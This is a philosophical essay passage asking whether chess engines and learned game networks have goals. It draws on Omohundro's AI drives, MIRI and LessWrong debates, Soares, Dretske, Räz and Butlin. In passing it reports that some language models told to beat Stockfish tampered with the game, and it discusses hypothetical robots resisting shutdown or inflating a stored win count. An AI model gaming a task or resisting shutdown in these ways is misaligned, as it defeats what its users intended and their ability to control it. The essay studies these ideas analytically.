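Stockfish does not satisfy the first three assumptions. It scores a line of moves by how the current game stands at the end of it, so later games do not affect the score. A robot whose goal covered only the current game would get 1 for finishing it and 0 for leaving the board, so it would finish the game. Stockfish's model of the world is a chess position plus a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether a king may still castle. The model does not include a plug or a roboticist, and the program can choose only legal moves. Stockfish does satisfy the fifth assumption, because its score includes no penalty for harming people, but it is still harmless.

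Even with enough computing power to follow every line to the end of the game, Stockfish would never find a move that protects its power supply. Omohundro said in his talk that an intelligent machine will treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve, but Stockfish can only solve problems that arise on the board.

Omohundro's premise that more resources lead to better chess is true of Stockfish, which plays better with more time. The engine manages its own clock, but it does so by a rule its developers wrote. Its search does not compare thinking for longer with thinking for less time, as it compares one move with another. The program has no rule for obtaining more memory or a second computer, so it uses what the user gives it.

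In his talk, Omohundro also described a robot whose goal is to maximise a stored count of its wins. Such a robot would do best to stop playing and increase the count directly. His remedy for this fault is to define the goal by what happens in the world. Stockfish's search also maximises a number in the computer's memory, but the engine never tampers with the number, because writing to memory is not among the moves it compares.

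*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, turns these limits into an objection of principle. It questions whether programs have goals at all, since people define both the algorithm and the space it searches. Even if we say that a chess program has a goal, the post argues, that goal has meaning only within the search space, so by definition the program cannot pursue it by other means. The post adds that it would beg the question to reply that someone might extend the search space. It gives the example of a military drone that can identify and kill people. If we taught the drone chess, we should not be surprised when it killed its opponent.

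The conclusion is right about ordinary engines, but it doesn't follow from the definition of a goal. People can specify goals that go beyond the actions a program can take. A thermostat's owner may want a warm house, for example, although the thermostat can only switch the heating on and off. The drone example also supports much of what Omohundro wanted to show. The drone would kill its opponent to win at chess, so a harmless goal becomes dangerous when the system pursuing it has enough options.

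### "Chess bots do not have goals"

The same disagreement came up again over *The Problem* (2025), an introduction by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to the risk of human extinction from AI. MIRI holds that solving problems over a long time horizon amounts to goal-oriented behaviour, and used chess as an example. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a LessWrong forum post, objected that a chess bot does not behave like something trying to win. The bot doesn't seek out more games or try to frustrate a human opponent. If the opponent makes an illegal move, it neither claims the game nor makes an illegal move in return.

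Another reason the post's author gives is that after training, the bot gets no reward for winning and no feedback when it loses. This is close to the current-learning claim and is the weaker part of the case, because a frozen network still favours winning moves after the rewards stop. The author adds that the bot doesn't know that successive positions belong to the same game. That is true of Ruoss and colleagues' transformer, but Stockfish also receives the earlier moves so that it can recognise repetitions.

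The main, and better, argument is that many different utility functions would lead a bot to choose the same legal moves, but only a few of them would still look like "trying to win" outside chess. One bot might aim to win by any means, and another to name the move that would be best if both sides kept to the rules. Nobody could tell the two apart by their games. Training on legal moves does nothing to push a network toward the first aim, and any part of the network that dealt with the rest of the world would waste computation.

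One reader replied that nobody was predicting that Stockfish would become a superintelligence. MIRI's point was that a superintelligence would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is on the board. The author suspected that Eliezer Yudkowsky and many others did think a chess bot would become dangerous with enough optimisation. A MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* had never heard anyone say this, though Omohundro's opening claim is close to it.

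The employee thinks chess systems are safe because their range of possible actions is very small, "not because they aren't pursuing goals". One can list every output beforehand and check whether any could do harm. A chess move consists of the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, so there are only 64 × 63 = 4,032 outputs, plus the choice of piece when a pawn promotes. Nobody could check every output of a system that writes text or controls a computer.

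The author then suggested that the narrowness of the training matters more than the number of outputs. A language model has an enormous number of possible outputs, but the author would expect one trained to play chess to become good at the game without acquiring any desire to win. By the author's definition, a system is goal-oriented if a simple description of its utility function explains what it does, including outside its usual domain. The author accepts that "trying to win" explains a bot's moves very well within chess.

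### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), Soares had already proposed a definition of wanting that includes chess engines. He says that an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. This is nearly the plasticity-and-persistence test, and it likewise makes no claim about the system's internals. An engine that wins however its opponent moves wants to win in this sense. Soares treats wanting as a matter of degree. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk as though it did.

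Some of Soares's readers rejected the chess example. One pointed out that if he turned the board over, swapped the pieces or refused to make the engine's moves for it, the engine would do nothing to stop him. He argued that if the engine wants to win, knowing that an AI wants something doesn't help us predict how it will behave in the real world, and that if the engine doesn't want to win, a program can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything. Another reader answered for Soares that the engine wants to win within the boundaries of the space it operates in.

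If we know that an engine plays to win, we can predict much of what it will do during a game. We can predict little from this about what a more general system will do when someone tries to switch it off, so Soares needs a further argument. He argues that the real world keeps producing new kinds of obstacles, so a system that succeeds at long projects there must be good at overcoming obstacles in general. In chess, the only obstacles are the opponent's legal moves, so an engine can be extremely persistent without that general ability.

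A third reader doubted that a system wants to X just because it can find the best way to X, since it might be equally good at finding the best way to Y. The same is true of CadiaPlayer, but it still plays each game for the result that scores highest under that game's rules.

### Engines, or the word "goal"

If the two sides disagreed about engines, their predictions of how an engine would behave should differ in some situation. They don't differ in any of the cases the two sides discuss.

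| What happens | What a person bent on winning might do | What an engine does |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent finds a strong defence | Change plan | Changes plan |
| The opponent is a beginner | Set traps | Plays the move that is best against strong replies |
| Someone takes away its rook | Object | Searches from the new position |
| The game ends | Look for another | Waits for a command |
| Someone is about to turn it off | Argue or resist | Stops when told to |

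Judging from their arguments, both sides would fill in the last column the same way. The post's author concludes from the lower rows that the engine has no goal of winning, and the MIRI employee concludes from the first row that it has one. Their dispute about present engines is therefore mostly about the word "goal". The rows are not all alike, however. An engine that does not object to losing its rook, but then plays as well as it can from the worse position, is still playing to win.

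Dennett's intentional stance offers a way to choose between the two uses of the word, because its predictions depend on the machine's information as well as its goal. Stockfish has information about a chess position but none about power supplies, so someone taking the stance should predict that it will try to win on the board and do nothing about the plug. "Trying to win" gives the wrong prediction only if we assume the engine knows what we know. Similarly, a correspondence player who doesn't know that his opponent is using a computer won't protest, but nobody infers from this that he doesn't mind losing.

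With this defence, we could attribute any goal to any system. For example, we could say that a pocket calculator wants to win at chess but has no information about the game. To rule this out, we have to establish what information a system has without assuming the goal, and the goal has to predict something the system does. We can tell what information an engine has from its inputs and code. The goal of winning predicts thousands of the engine's moves, but it predicts nothing the calculator does.

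### Adding an option to the small tree

The two sides disagree about the word and also about what would happen if a system like this had more options. The MIRI employee's view suggests that an engine's goal is harmless only because its range of moves is small. The post's author thinks the goal would not extend to new options by itself. We can try out both views on the small tree from Shannon's design.

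In that tree, White could take a protected pawn (A, worth −8) or make a quiet move (B, worth 0). Suppose a programmer adds a third option, C, in which White removes Black's queen from the board by hand. If Black cannot win anything back, C is worth +9, and minimax chooses it. The program doesn't have to learn anything, and its evaluation function needs no change, since it scores a position without regard to how the position arose. Before the change, the program left the queen on the board only because removing it by hand was not on its list of moves.

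The employee is right about this option. But to add it, the programmer had to put C on the list of moves and specify the position that follows. The program would also need an arm before C could affect a real board. Adding an option such as "stop the roboticist" takes still more work, because no arrangement of pieces represents a robot that is still plugged in. The evaluation function does not cover that outcome, so someone would have to decide what it is worth. In this case, the post's author is right that the goal does not extend by itself.

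Leela's policy network has no output for C, so when it plays without search it could not choose C until someone added one and trained the network to use it. The searching program can use a new option at once, as it can use new scores, because it works out the consequences of each option when it has to move. It can combine its options in ingenious ways, but searching cannot add a kind of action that its program does not represent.

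Language models have a much wider range of options than chess engines. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports Palisade Research's finding that some language models told to win against Stockfish interfered with the game instead of outplaying it. This isn't a controlled comparison, since a language model differs from an engine in almost every respect. Still, Stockfish searches chess positions much better than the language models do, and it could not have interfered in the same way. The result doesn't refute the post's prediction about a language model trained on chess, because these models had been instructed to win and need not have had any lasting desire to do so.

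Trial and error can find methods that a search cannot. Suppose a faulty change made Stockfish keep using the processor during its opponent's turn. When Fishtest played the old and new versions against each other on one computer, the new version would slow the old one down, and if nobody noticed, it might win enough games to pass. Some of its wins would then come from a method that appears nowhere in its search tree.

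## Whether goals must come from learning: Dretske, Räz and Butlin

The dispute over Omohundro's robot was about how far a chess engine's goal extends. Learning came up only in passing, when *Chess bots do not have goals* remarked that a trained bot no longer gets a reward for winning. Some philosophers think learning matters much more. Fred Dretske argued that a system acts on its thoughts only if it has learned to do so. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, and Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, later made related arguments about machine learning. They mostly write about *agency*, the capacity to act, but Butlin holds that all and only agents have goals in the sense that interests him. If any of these arguments is sound, a hand-written chess engine is not trying to win.

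### Dretske: behaviour that thought governs

A threatening letter can cut the finger of the person who opens it, but its message has nothing to do with the cut. Dretske thought that an inner state could cause behaviour in the same irrelevant way. For an action, he required that the *content* of the state, what it is about, help to explain the behaviour. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A system performs an action only if the content of an inner state helps to explain what it does.
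2. The content depends on what the state indicates. For example, a bird's visual system may enter a certain state when red pellets are in view.
3. The content can therefore help to explain the behaviour only if the state came to cause the behaviour *because* of what it indicates.
4. Learning brings this about. The bird pecks at various things, finds the red pellets good to eat, and forms a connection between the visual state and pecking. The connection forms partly because the state goes together with red pellets.
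5. So there is no action without learning.

Step 3 relies on a distinction that Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993) illustrates with his thermostat. When the temperature in his house falls below 68 degrees, the drop is the *triggering cause* of the heater coming on. The *structuring cause* is the work of whoever connected the thermostat to the heater and not to the washing machine. Dretske thinks reasons explain behaviour by giving its structuring cause. When we say the bird pecks because it believes there are pellets in front of it, we are explaining how the visual state came to be connected with pecking.

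Shannon's design has inner states that match the board. Some of them record that a pawn attacks White's queen, and they affect the program's moves. But a programmer connected these states to the moves, so the program fails Dretske's learning condition. AlphaGo Zero's network meets the condition because training shaped its responses to positions by how games turned out. It still meets the condition with its weights frozen, since the condition concerns how the connections arose.

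Ludwig reports that Dretske identifies a basic desire for a result with a tendency to form connections of this kind when behaviour produces that result. A frozen network no longer has that tendency. Taken literally, Dretske's theory therefore implies that the network keeps its beliefs about the board when training stops but loses its desire to win. He could reply that the desire the network had during training still explains its moves, as part of their structuring cause.

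Ludwig thinks that people who ask for someone's reasons are not asking about that person's distant past, and he has two further objections. One is that no particular behaviour follows from a belief alone. A man who believes you have insulted him may hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants. A learned connection between one state and one movement cannot explain this variety. Similarly, when a rook attacks its queen, a chess program that searches may retreat the queen, block the attack or give the queen up for checkmate. Dretske's model fits a program that stores a reply to each position better than it fits one that searches.

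Ludwig's other objection is that, on Dretske's theory, a state's content arrives too late to explain how the state came to cause the behaviour. The state acquires its content only by coming to cause the behaviour, so the connection is explained only by the fact that the state used to indicate something. Even if the content points us to this earlier fact, Ludwig finds it mysterious why we would then mention the content at all.

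Jerry Fodor raised a related problem for Dretske, who allows a state to misrepresent something only after learning has given it a function. Fodor saw no principled way to say when learning ends. A frozen network's training ends on an exact date, but the developers may have stopped it because they ran out of money, and it would be odd if the network could be wrong about a chess position only from then on.

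### Why design or evolution could not do the same

Steps 1 to 3 of Dretske's argument require only that a state came to cause the behaviour because of what it indicates, and do not mention learning. The thermostat meets this requirement, since whoever connected its sensor to the heater used that sensor because it indicates temperature. According to Butlin, Dennett (1991) objected in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* by asking why learning, rather than evolution or design, must establish the connection.

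Butlin considers two answers. The simpler is that without the learning condition, thermostats and plants would be agents. Dretske's own example was the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, so some state inside the plant must correlate with the season and cause the change. Butlin calls this answer unsatisfying. It shows that the definition needs a further condition, but not that the condition has to be learning. Requiring the system to compare the consequences of its possible outputs would also exclude the thermostat and the plant, and it would let in Shannon's program.

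The other answer is based on autonomy, meaning some independence from what the designers knew. A chess engine depends on people for the rules of chess and its piece values, but it has some independence in its choice of moves because, as Ashby's reasoning showed, its designers did not know which move it would choose in most positions. Anyone who appeals to autonomy has to explain why independence in what a system starts with matters more than independence in what it works out. Butlin says that the learning condition still needs fuller justification, and he grants it to Dretske in order to discuss a different weakness. His paper therefore does not settle whether a hand-written engine's lack of learning prevents it from having goals.

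Dretske accepted consequences that others would find awkward. He denied that there are any innate beliefs, so in his view a newly hatched cuckoo has no reason for rolling the other eggs out of the nest, because it has had no chance to learn that they are rivals. Mayr's closed programs, by contrast, can have goals without learning. In 1993 Dretske also wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, since nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had discussed learning in neural networks in his earlier book.

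McNamara's *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a commentary on that 1993 paper, separates a system's acquiring an inner state from that state's becoming a representation. It suggests that engineers could install the state in advance, "destined" to represent something specific once the machine deals with its surroundings. Even if representation needs a history, then, a short one might be enough, and the designers would have fixed its result beforehand.

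### Räz: a mechanism of one's own

Räz does not require an agent to have reasons or beliefs. He argues from control:

1. An agent has control over what it does.
2. It has control only if the mechanism that produces its behaviour belongs to it.
3. A mechanism comes to belong to a system only through learning.

In support of step 3, he points out that nobody is an agent at birth, and that people become agents by acting on the world and noticing how it responds. Most of his support comes from a small learning program called the PS model, taken from the physicist Hans Briegel and others. In one of its tasks, an attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the program has to move the same way. The program starts with a weight of 1 for each response to each arrow, and chooses a response with a probability proportional to its weight. When a response succeeds, its weight for that arrow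 increases by 1. After one success with a given arrow, the program chooses correctly with probability 2/3, and after nine with probability 10/11, provided it forgets nothing.

According to Räz, everything about the learning program's output is at first either up to its designers or random. Later, its weights are neither up to the designers nor random, so he regards them as up to the program. He compares it with a hard-wired program whose designers have connected each arrow to the right move. The hard-wired program plays perfectly from the beginning, but he denies that it is even a rudimentary agent. If the arrows reverse their meaning after 250 rounds, its success rate drops to zero and stays there, while the learning program's drops from over 90 per cent to under 10 and then recovers.

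Räz describes an improved hard-wired program that tries one response to an arrow, keeps it if it earns a reward, and otherwise switches. This program copes with the reversal, and its behaviour depends on its past, but Räz still refuses to call it an agent because its designers told it how to react "in every possible situation". He compares it to a database with an output for every possible history. He thinks a real agent's mechanism must itself be able to change through contact with the environment.

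This comparison fits a table of tic-tac-toe moves, but it doesn't fit Shannon's design, which has no stored reaction to most positions. Its programmers told it how to *work out* a reaction. Räz might say that a fixed rule and a position determine the move, so the programmers implicitly prescribed every move. But that argument, like Samuel's, applies to learning programs too, since the learning rule and history of rewards in Räz's program determine its weights. The program also uses random numbers, but Räz wants his own argument to work even if a deterministic process generates them.

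Räz's better reply is that his learning program changes its mechanism, whereas the engine only receives new positions. But the learning rule is also part of the mechanism, and the program did not learn it. Räz acknowledges this and proposes programs with more flexible rules, but a rule for changing the learning rule would also have to come from somewhere. If learning can give a system ownership of anything, some mechanism the system never learned must be enough to start the process. It is then unclear why a search procedure could not also be enough.

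Räz also argues that learning becomes a practical necessity in complicated surroundings. His example is a program that has to find its way round walls to a target in a grid of 54 squares. A hard-wired program that stored every path would need a huge memory, because if any square can be a wall, there are 2^54 arrangements, or about 18 quadrillion. The PS model instead learns a good path, and training reduces the steps it needs from several hundred to about 15. Räz overlooks a third option, which is to search a map. A program can mark the squares one step from the start, then those two steps away, and so on, until it reaches the target. In Räz's maze, which has 46 open squares, it would mark each open square at most once and find the shortest route, which takes 14 steps, without storing any paths or learning anything.

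The learning program has no map, so it faces a harder task than the searching one. But a chess program has the equivalent of a map, because it has the rules. Shannon rejected a dictionary of moves for the same reason that Räz rejects stored paths, and proposed search instead. A program that cannot store every answer needs some other method, and learning is only one of those available.

In another of Räz's tasks, which resembles chess more closely, the program sees arrows whose colours never repeat. A version that treats each coloured arrow as new never does better than chance. Räz concludes that this version cannot act in the task, but that one able to pick out an arrow's direction can. Middlegame positions in chess also rarely repeat, so learning helps in them only if it generalises, as AlphaGo Zero's does. A search, however, can start from a position unlike any earlier one.

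### Butlin: outputs that lead to later success

Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions let in too much. AlexNet, an influential neural network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. Training connected an inner pattern that occurs with pictures of pandas to the output "panda", and it did so because the pattern goes together with pandas. AlexNet thus meets Dretske's conditions, but Butlin does not think it pursues anything. He compares it to a heart, which has a function without being an agent. His own argument has four main steps:

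1. To pursue a goal is to be subject to a standard of success. A glacier affects its surroundings, but there is nothing it is supposed to achieve.
2. A history can supply such a standard. The heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts persisted through natural selection by pumping blood. Feedback in learning can do something similar, by preserving features of a system that have certain effects.
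3. Most histories of this kind supply only functions. A system has a goal when the process that shaped it used information about how outputs affect later inputs, and promoted success over a whole series of them.
4. So a system has goals only if it has a history of this more specific kind.

In *supervised learning*, the system receives the right answer to each example, and its own answer does not affect which example comes next. In *reinforcement learning*, the system's output affects the next situation, and it receives a reward instead of the right answer. It may have to choose an output that earns nothing now to earn more later. Butlin's main example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. DQN corrects its stored values using the same kind of prediction error that explained the rats' habits, but gives later rewards less weight.

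If a chess program learned this way, it could learn to sacrifice its queen. Suppose the sacrifice earns no reward, checkmate on the next turn earns 1, later rewards count in full, and each update changes a value by half the error. All values start at 0. In the first game, only the checkmating move's value changes, rising to 0.5. In the second game, the sacrifice leads to a move now worth 0.5, so the error is 0.5 and the sacrifice's value rises to 0.25. Over many games, the program learns to value the sacrifice because it leads to checkmate. A minimax search finds the same connection in one game by looking ahead.

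Butlin recognises that looking ahead can also serve a goal. He describes R-Max, an algorithm that explores its surroundings, records in tables the results and rewards of each action, and then searches a fixed number of steps ahead. He considers a system that uses R-Max to be an agent. Shannon's type A program chooses its moves by much the same kind of calculation, but a programmer supplied its description of the game. Butlin says that such planners are not generally agents, because planning from a supplied model involves no learning, and planners "have little autonomy".

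Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, gives search a more prominent role. He argues that reinforcement learners that search forward with a model are capable of a form of agency that we may reasonably call acting for reasons. This kind of search therefore makes a simple agent more sophisticated, but it does not turn a planner that does not learn into an agent.

The table shows what the three theories seem to imply about four kinds of game program. For Dretske, the verdicts concern whether thought governs the program's moves.

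| Program | Dretske | Räz | Butlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written search program | No | No | No |
| Endgame table | No | No | No |
| AlphaZero's frozen network | Yes | Yes, if earlier learning is enough | Yes |
| Chess transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | Yes | Yes, if earlier learning is enough | No |

The last row follows from what Butlin writes about mimics. A network could learn by supervised training to copy everything a reinforcement learner does, but he denies that the copy would be an agent, because its training was not sensitive to the later effects of its outputs. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer, which learned this way, was much stronger in their tournament than AlphaZero's network playing its most probable move. On Butlin's theory, AlphaZero's network would then have the goal of winning, but the stronger transformer would not.

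This is not a contradiction, because Butlin is not assessing how well a program plays. His claim is also less opposed to the earlier tests because his theory is not meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act in a goal-directed way rather than from habit. CadiaPlayer, which changes its moves as soon as the scores in the rules change, can therefore pass the devaluation test without conflicting with his theory. He and a defender of the hand-written engine may mean different things by "goal".

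Some of Butlin's wording might also allow a chess engine to have goals. His introduction accepts a history of "learning or selection", and Fishtest might count as selection for an older Stockfish. His conclusion requires that an agent's dispositions arise from "learning or reasoning" that takes later effects into account, and a planner's moves do arise from such reasoning. But his formal definition requires a process that includes learning, and he applies that requirement to planners.

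### Reasoning at the moment of choice

Butlin considers an alternative view on which an output is an action because of the reasoning that immediately precedes it. The moves of Shannon's program would then count as actions because of its search, whatever the program's history. Butlin objects that this view has trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN. Neither reasons much before responding, but DQN, unlike AlexNet, produces its outputs because of what they lead to later. He adds that DQN shares important features with systems that do search ahead.

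The objection works against the view that reasoning at the moment of choice is *necessary* for a goal, but not against the view that it is *sufficient*. Someone who holds the second view can say that Shannon's program qualifies because it searches, that DQN qualifies because of its training, and that AlexNet fails because it has neither search nor that kind of training. The example of DQN does not show that a program that searches ahead also needs a history of learning.

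Butlin might ask what the two routes have in common, since unrelated conditions would not make much of a theory. An answer can be found in his own discussion, where he observes that a system can choose outputs for their later effects either because its learning passes rewards back to earlier outputs or because it uses a learned model to predict those effects. In both cases, the effects of an output help explain why the system produces it. This is equally true if a programmer supplied the model. Butlin even says that a robot programmed to move efficiently through a maze would "produce instrumental outputs without learning".

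An instrumental output must be a means to some end. Butlin can say that the maze robot's outputs serve only its designer's purpose, but his case then depends on the robot's goal being derived, and the history of Deep Blue gave reasons to doubt that being derived disqualifies a goal. He can also say that the engine has a function rather than a goal, but he holds that a goal, unlike a function, belongs to a whole system and applies to a series of its outputs. A chess engine is also a whole system, and it chooses its moves for how they contribute to the result of a game.

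Not every search supports a case for goal pursuit without learning. Butlin discusses translation programs that generate several sentences and return the most probable one. They don't look for a sentence that will bring about a better input. A chess engine's search does take future inputs into account, because it compares the positions that its opponent's replies could produce.

### The duplicate with no past

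In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, the molecules there form an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate, known as *Swampman*, walks to Davidson's house and seems to carry on his work, but it has never learned anything. If goals must come from learning, Swampman is not trying to get home, although it moves exactly as Davidson would.

Many people take this as a reason to reject historical theories. Ludwig uses a similar case, a person who has existed for exactly five minutes. He thinks we would be comfortable explaining this person's behaviour by his reasons, especially if the person turned out to be oneself. Butlin instead accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent, and cites Ruth Millikan in support. Her *Explanation in Biopsychology* explores the idea that terms such as "belief" and "desire", like biologists' terms for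 functions, classify things by their evolutionary history rather than their current dispositions.

Game programs provide a version of the case that doesn't depend on intuitions about people. Suppose a disk fault happens to produce a file with exactly the same weights as AlphaZero's trained network. The accidental network would play the same moves as the trained one and change them in the same way when the opponent found a good defence. On Butlin's theory, only the trained network would have a goal, although nobody could tell the two apart by watching them play or reading the files.

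A defender can reply that history often matters without leaving a visible trace. A perfect forgery of a banknote is not a banknote, because it did not come from the bank. But people have a reason to care about a banknote's origin, which determines who has to honour it. The two networks' different origins explain how each file came to contain its numbers, but it is harder to say what else they explain. The program moves its rook to the seventh rank in a particular position because of those numbers, which are the same in both files.

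Butlin attributes agency to particular running systems, not to algorithms, but most copies of a game network have never been trained themselves. He can say that a copy inherits the original's training history, since biologists explain a heart's function by what earlier hearts did. A file that had the same weights by accident would have no original to inherit from. But if a programmer printed out a trained network's weights and typed them into another computer, Butlin would have to decide whether the new network inherited that history.

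### What a counterexample needs

The argument against the learning-history claim depends on the premises that some hand-written engine never learned and that it nevertheless plays to win. The second premise is weak because the three tests of goal pursuit that support it are not based on how a system came about. The engine therefore refutes the learning-history claim only for people who already accept a test on which history doesn't matter.

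Those who think goals must come from learning also rely on judgements about cases. Räz expects us to be reluctant to call his hard-wired program an agent, and Butlin begins from the impression that image classifiers are not agents. These are reasonable starting points, but both judgements can be explained without reference to learning, because neither Räz's program nor the image classifier AlexNet compares the results of different possible outputs. A searching engine does, so it is a much harder case for a theory that requires learning. Defenders of such a theory need to show what the engine lacks besides a history of learning. The arguments from control and autonomy were meant to do this, but they either apply to learning programs too or leave it unclear why working out a move is not enough.

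A much simpler argument is enough against the current-learning claim. Suppose a network that is still training has the goal of winning, and someone switches off its training just before its next move. The weights and the position are the same, so the network gives each move the same probability as it would have if training had continued. The only difference is what would happen to the weights afterwards. A defender of the claim has to say that the goal has disappeared although nothing that produces the move has changed.

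One can accept this argument and still hold that goals depend on a system's history. Butlin considers the view that agents are systems with the capacity to learn, and finds it somewhat attractive. He rejects it because an action is an output with the right kind of cause, and training remains one of the causes after it ends. His view also implies that a network with random weights is not yet an agent, even if it will soon learn a lot. The current-learning claim implies that Swampman could have goals at once and that a frozen network would have none, and Butlin disagrees on both.

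Räz's requirement that a mechanism be able to change comes closer to the current-learning claim. If someone stopped his PS model's learning after 240 successful rounds, it would go on blocking the attacker just as well until the arrows reversed, then fail and never recover. The frozen program can therefore overcome fewer kinds of disturbance, as Wiener complained of players with a fixed table of merits, but this doesn't show that it had stopped defending before the reversal. Similarly, a man who can no longer form lasting memories may still cross the room to get a glass of water. He needs to remember what he is doing until he gets there, and that memory corresponds to an engine's working state.

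### Adaptability, organisms and frames of reference

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed another condition of this kind in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They require an agent to be interactive, autonomous and *adaptable*, which means that its interactions can change the rules by which it moves from one state to another. They apply these conditions relative to a *level of abstraction*, a choice of which features of the system to observe. Whether Stockfish counts as adaptable therefore depends on the level chosen. An observer who sees only its moves may find that it treats similar positions differently after a long search, as if its rules had changed, while someone who reads the code sees fixed rules that operate on changing history tables.

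David Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this kind of relativity to agency in general. They argue that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a frame of reference, which includes choices such as where to draw the system's boundary. Rajcic and Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, the learning-history claim can't be an objective truth about goals, and an engine can't be an objective counterexample to it.

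Some theories deny that engines have goals for reasons unrelated to learning. In *Machine Wanting* (2013), the biologist Daniel McShea argued that wants are physical things and that no chain of pure logic can end in a want. In his view, a goal-directed system moves inside a larger field that directs it and brings it back when it strays. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) builds an account of agency on the same theory, emphasizing hierarchical structure and control. Barandiaran and Rama, who base success and error on an agent's patterns of sensing and moving, would presumably also say that a chess program lacks what a goal requires.

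One reason to doubt these theories is that an engine's search might serve as McShea's field, since it redirects the choice of moves whenever the opponent disturbs the plan. But even if the theories are correct, they do not support any of the claims about learning. Samuel's checkers program adjusted its weights after experience, but like Shannon's design, it was not a living body. If programs lack goals because they have no body or directing field, teaching them to learn from their games will not give them any.
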